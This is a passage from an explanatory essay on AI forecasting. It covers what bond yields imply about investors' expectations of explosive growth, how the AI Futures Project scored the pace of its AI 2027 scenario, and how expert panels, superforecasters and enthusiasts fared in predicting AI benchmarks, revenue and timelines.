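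The test has trouble detecting a small chance of extreme growth. Suppose investors in mid-2026 give the modest scenario a 90% chance and the extreme scenario 10%, and that consumption rises in line with GDP. With *γ* = 1, the real rate on a bond maturing at the start of 2030 would be about 0.7 percentage points higher than if they were certain of the modest scenario, compared with about 7.5 points higher if they were certain of the extreme one. Bond yields can therefore show that investors don't confidently expect the extreme scenario, but can't show that they dismiss it.

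Consumption may also not follow GDP. In the extreme scenario, the owners of capital receive the whole gain while cognitive workers lose pay and jobs. Workers who expect this have good reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Rich investors might not spend much of their gains soon either. In Korinek and colleagues' model, which doesn't include saving decisions, the return on capital rises from 6.5% without AI to only 8.3% in the extreme scenario. A bond trader relying on that model would be looking for a change of less than two percentage points, which other events could easily produce or conceal.

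Another objection is that markets may be wrong. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who expects explosive growth could then profit by borrowing or by betting against long-term bonds. But such a bet pays off only when other investors change their minds or growth speeds up, and a trader can run out of money before then. If humanity goes extinct, the bet never pays off. Low long-term interest rates are therefore better evidence of what most investors believe than of what will happen.

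*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On the simple theory, an impressive model should push long-term yields up. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, across ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a fall in expected consumption growth, in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome, or in both. An extreme outcome could be either extinction or enormous abundance, so the releases may have reassured investors or disappointed them. Yields could fall even when a new model was an improvement, if investors had expected more from it. There were also few major releases, and plenty of other economic news comes out over several weeks. The results are still evidence against the idea that investors were steadily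 coming to expect explosive growth in those two years.

Yields will be harder to interpret in the late 2020s. According to Furman, spending on data centres already raises interest rates by adding demand to an economy at full employment. Inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, and Brown notes that strong growth gives the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Real yields could therefore rise because of the building boom or monetary policy, even if nobody expects explosive growth. If investors demanded higher real rates for the late 2030s while short-term rates stayed the same, that would be better evidence that they expect it, because a temporary construction boom would mostly affect the next few years.

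## Scoring earlier scenarios and forecasts

Economic data is not yet sufficient to distinguish between the models, but some forecasts about AI itself can already be checked. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, contains enough dated numbers to compare its predicted pace with the actual one. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the group raised the estimate to 70–90%.

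### Measuring the pace of a scenario

The graders list the claims that have a number and a date, find out when the world reached each number, and calculate

*pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took*

For example, the leading AI company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and reached $500 billion in October. This growth took two to three months in the scenario and six to seven in reality, so OpenAI moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, depending on the exact dates used. The project's own figure was 44%.

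If the world hasn't reached a predicted level yet, the graders can look up when the scenario passed today's level. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points a month in the scenario, but the real score has risen by only 30 points after six months. The scenario reached that gain in three months, so real progress is 50% as fast as the scenario's.

The last step is to average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concern computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The project prefers to average within each category first, so that computing power doesn't dominate, which gives 58–66%. This is sound because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. But the choice of average can move a predicted date by almost a year. An event that the scenario puts at the start of 2027 would happen around May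 2027 at a pace of 84% and in April 2028 at 58%.

### Hits and misses

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| Lead over US competitors, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
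| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | 4 or 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The two figures for China's lag come from two versions of the August update, both based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Flawed tests may partly explain the miss on SWE-bench, the set of software repairs. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might have struggled to score 85%.

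The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group had meant to show. Even the better grade is only weak evidence for the rest of the scenario, because the intended curve steepens over time and at first looks much like ordinary growth. It reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December.

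Uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, had the lowest grade in February, at 17%. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% average mostly reflects less relevant measures, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI slowed experienced developers down, and it now thinks it set uplift for early 2025 too high.

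A wrong starting value distorts the measured pace. Suppose a scenario starts with an uplift of 1.20x and adds 0.02 a month, while actual uplift starts at 1.03x and grows at the same rate. After ten months, actual uplift is 1.23x. The scenario reached that level in a month and a half, so the measured pace is 15%. After twenty months, actual uplift is 1.43x and the measured pace is 58%, although uplift grew at a constant rate throughout. Some of the improvement between February and August could have the same cause.

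The biggest error in the August grading concerns public attention to AI. The group had relied on a survey, which shows no increase. But the group thinks people talk about AI much more than they did a year ago, and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. Commenters on the forum version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), disagreed about this. One trusted the survey more than the group's impression, since forecasters who work on AI mostly meet people who care about it. The group agreed that outsiders with no other evidence should trust the survey more. It also relayed a suggestion that public attention doesn't belong in an estimate of how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace and make the forecast dates earlier.

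### Turning a pace into a date

The scenario starts in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project places the scenario's automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the predicted pace, reaching it would take 28 months, and at 60% it would take 35. The next table shows the same calculation for superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027 in the scenario.

| Pace | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
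|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

In every row, superintelligence arrives before 2030. It would arrive later only if the pace fell below 58%, the bottom of the range in the February grading. But the second column of dates has almost no evidence behind it, so the table is weak support for a very fast 2030. A reader of Second Thoughts points out that *AI 2027* has two parts. Until early 2027, AI gets steadily better at coding and companies build data centres. Then AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. The grading covers only the first part. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds back automated research, the takeoff could take many years even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 came true on time.

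The February grading includes a partial correction. At a 65% pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it used its AI Futures Model to account for this and moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

A pace below 100% also doesn't mean the scenario was badly made. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The pace therefore mainly tests one forecaster's central guess. Kokotajlo gives the method little weight, and in August it moved his forecast for the automated coder forward by only a month.

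### Problems with self-grading

The AI Futures Project wrote the predictions, chose the measures and decided the grades, so it has many chances to favor itself, even unintentionally. It publishes a spreadsheet of its estimates that others can check, and the low grade it gave itself for uplift suggests that it isn't simply protecting its reputation. But grading by an outside group that didn't know which answer the project hoped for would be a better safeguard against bias than the project's own care.

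The two gradings also don't measure the same thing. In August, the group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Each decision is defensible, but the dropped benchmark predictions include the miss on SWE-bench, so the average could have risen even if progress hadn't sped up. Dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, would have lowered the average, and we can't infer the net effect from the two averages.

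Many of the scenario's claims don't include numbers. The project judges most of these to be on track, and some clearly are, such as the scenario's description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. Others are hard to grade. A commenter under the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that nobody can score a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

The most serious weakness is that an average can hide an error in one step of the calculation. Another comment on that page quotes the writer Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's older model, the source of GATE's default for the compute needed for full automation. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold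 at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. A grader who averaged scores for the three inputs would have counted two hits and one miss, even though the model's effective compute was too low by a factor of 65.

For an economic projection, separate grades are more useful than a single figure of 75%, which hides the differences between them. Revenue is ahead of schedule, computing power is roughly on time and uplift is far behind, so the industry is selling AI faster than expected but has had less help from it in research.

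### Expert panels have been too cautious

Forecasting panels avoid self-grading because the questions have fixed rules and someone else decides the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Three of the questions were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores AI actually reached, while superforecasters had assigned only 9%, 7% and 20%.

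The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Superforecasters tend to stay close to past rates of change, which seems to have made their forecasts less accurate on AI but helped them on other subjects.

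The institute's newer panel made a similar error. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The median expert probably is underestimating it, but this example makes the error look larger than it was. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three.

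In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with a longest reported horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. That result covered most of the growth that experts had expected over eight months. The expert median will prove too low if METR publishes a reliable result above 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

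In the panel's longer forecast, the median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, while going from 3.4 hours to eight at some point in 2030 implies one of roughly three years. Experts therefore seem to expect the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply, although nothing in METR's data suggests such a break. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. If the horizon doubles every four months from May 2026, it reaches eight hours before the end of 2026.

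### Enthusiasts were right about benchmarks and wrong about revenue

People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
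|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

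Their benchmark forecasts had no consistent bias. The large miss on Cybench came partly from people who thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

The clearest error was underestimating revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a baseline of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. The real figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline, but it rose 4.8-fold.

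Cotra came third in the same survey. Her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was far too low. She notes that forecasters are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be. For the end of 2026, she predicted a best ECI score of 169 and combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. By September, the best ECI score was 167, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reportedly had annualised revenue of about $135 billion. If those reports are accurate, she has again been close on capability and too low on revenue, though her range for revenue went up to $300 billion.

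### Forecasts that were too fast and dates that moved

Some well-known people have instead overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of that year, but it didn't. Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027 will soon be tested, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

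These examples don't cancel out the panels' errors, because people tend to remember the bold predictions, whereas a panel's median includes everyone who answered. Typical experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, while some prominent enthusiasts have predicted much too early a date for general AI, which is harder to achieve than any benchmark score.

Forecasters who publish regularly have revised their dates both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for general AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. We would expect revisions in both directions from people responding to noisy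 evidence. Any one date deserves little weight, since a quarter's news was enough to change it by more than a year.

Aggregate dates are harder to interpret. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel chose 2050, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. Much of the gap could come from definitions, since the institute requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An aggregate date can also move because different people join, even if no one has changed their mind, which is a reason to follow named individuals as well.

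### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to GDP?

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark scores than people who expected them later, so the accuracy of those predictions didn't show who was right about the longer term. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about what the scores mean. RE-Bench problems, for instance, have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

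Errors can also cancel out. In the equation of Korinek and colleagues, a forecaster who underestimates the share of work AI affects but overestimates the diffusion share can still get the productivity gain right. The panels' underestimates of AI capability therefore do not prove that their growth forecasts are too low. The forecasters also underestimated AI revenue, which is more closely related to GDP than benchmarks are, but revenue measures spending on AI rather than the gains from it.

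Suppose the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were so cautious about AI that all the probability they gave to slow progress belongs to rapid progress instead. By a rough calculation, their overall growth forecast would rise from about 2.5% to 3.0% a year. A larger correction would require evidence that capable AI raises output more than economists think. No forecast of that effect has come due, and the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 can't be scored until 2030.
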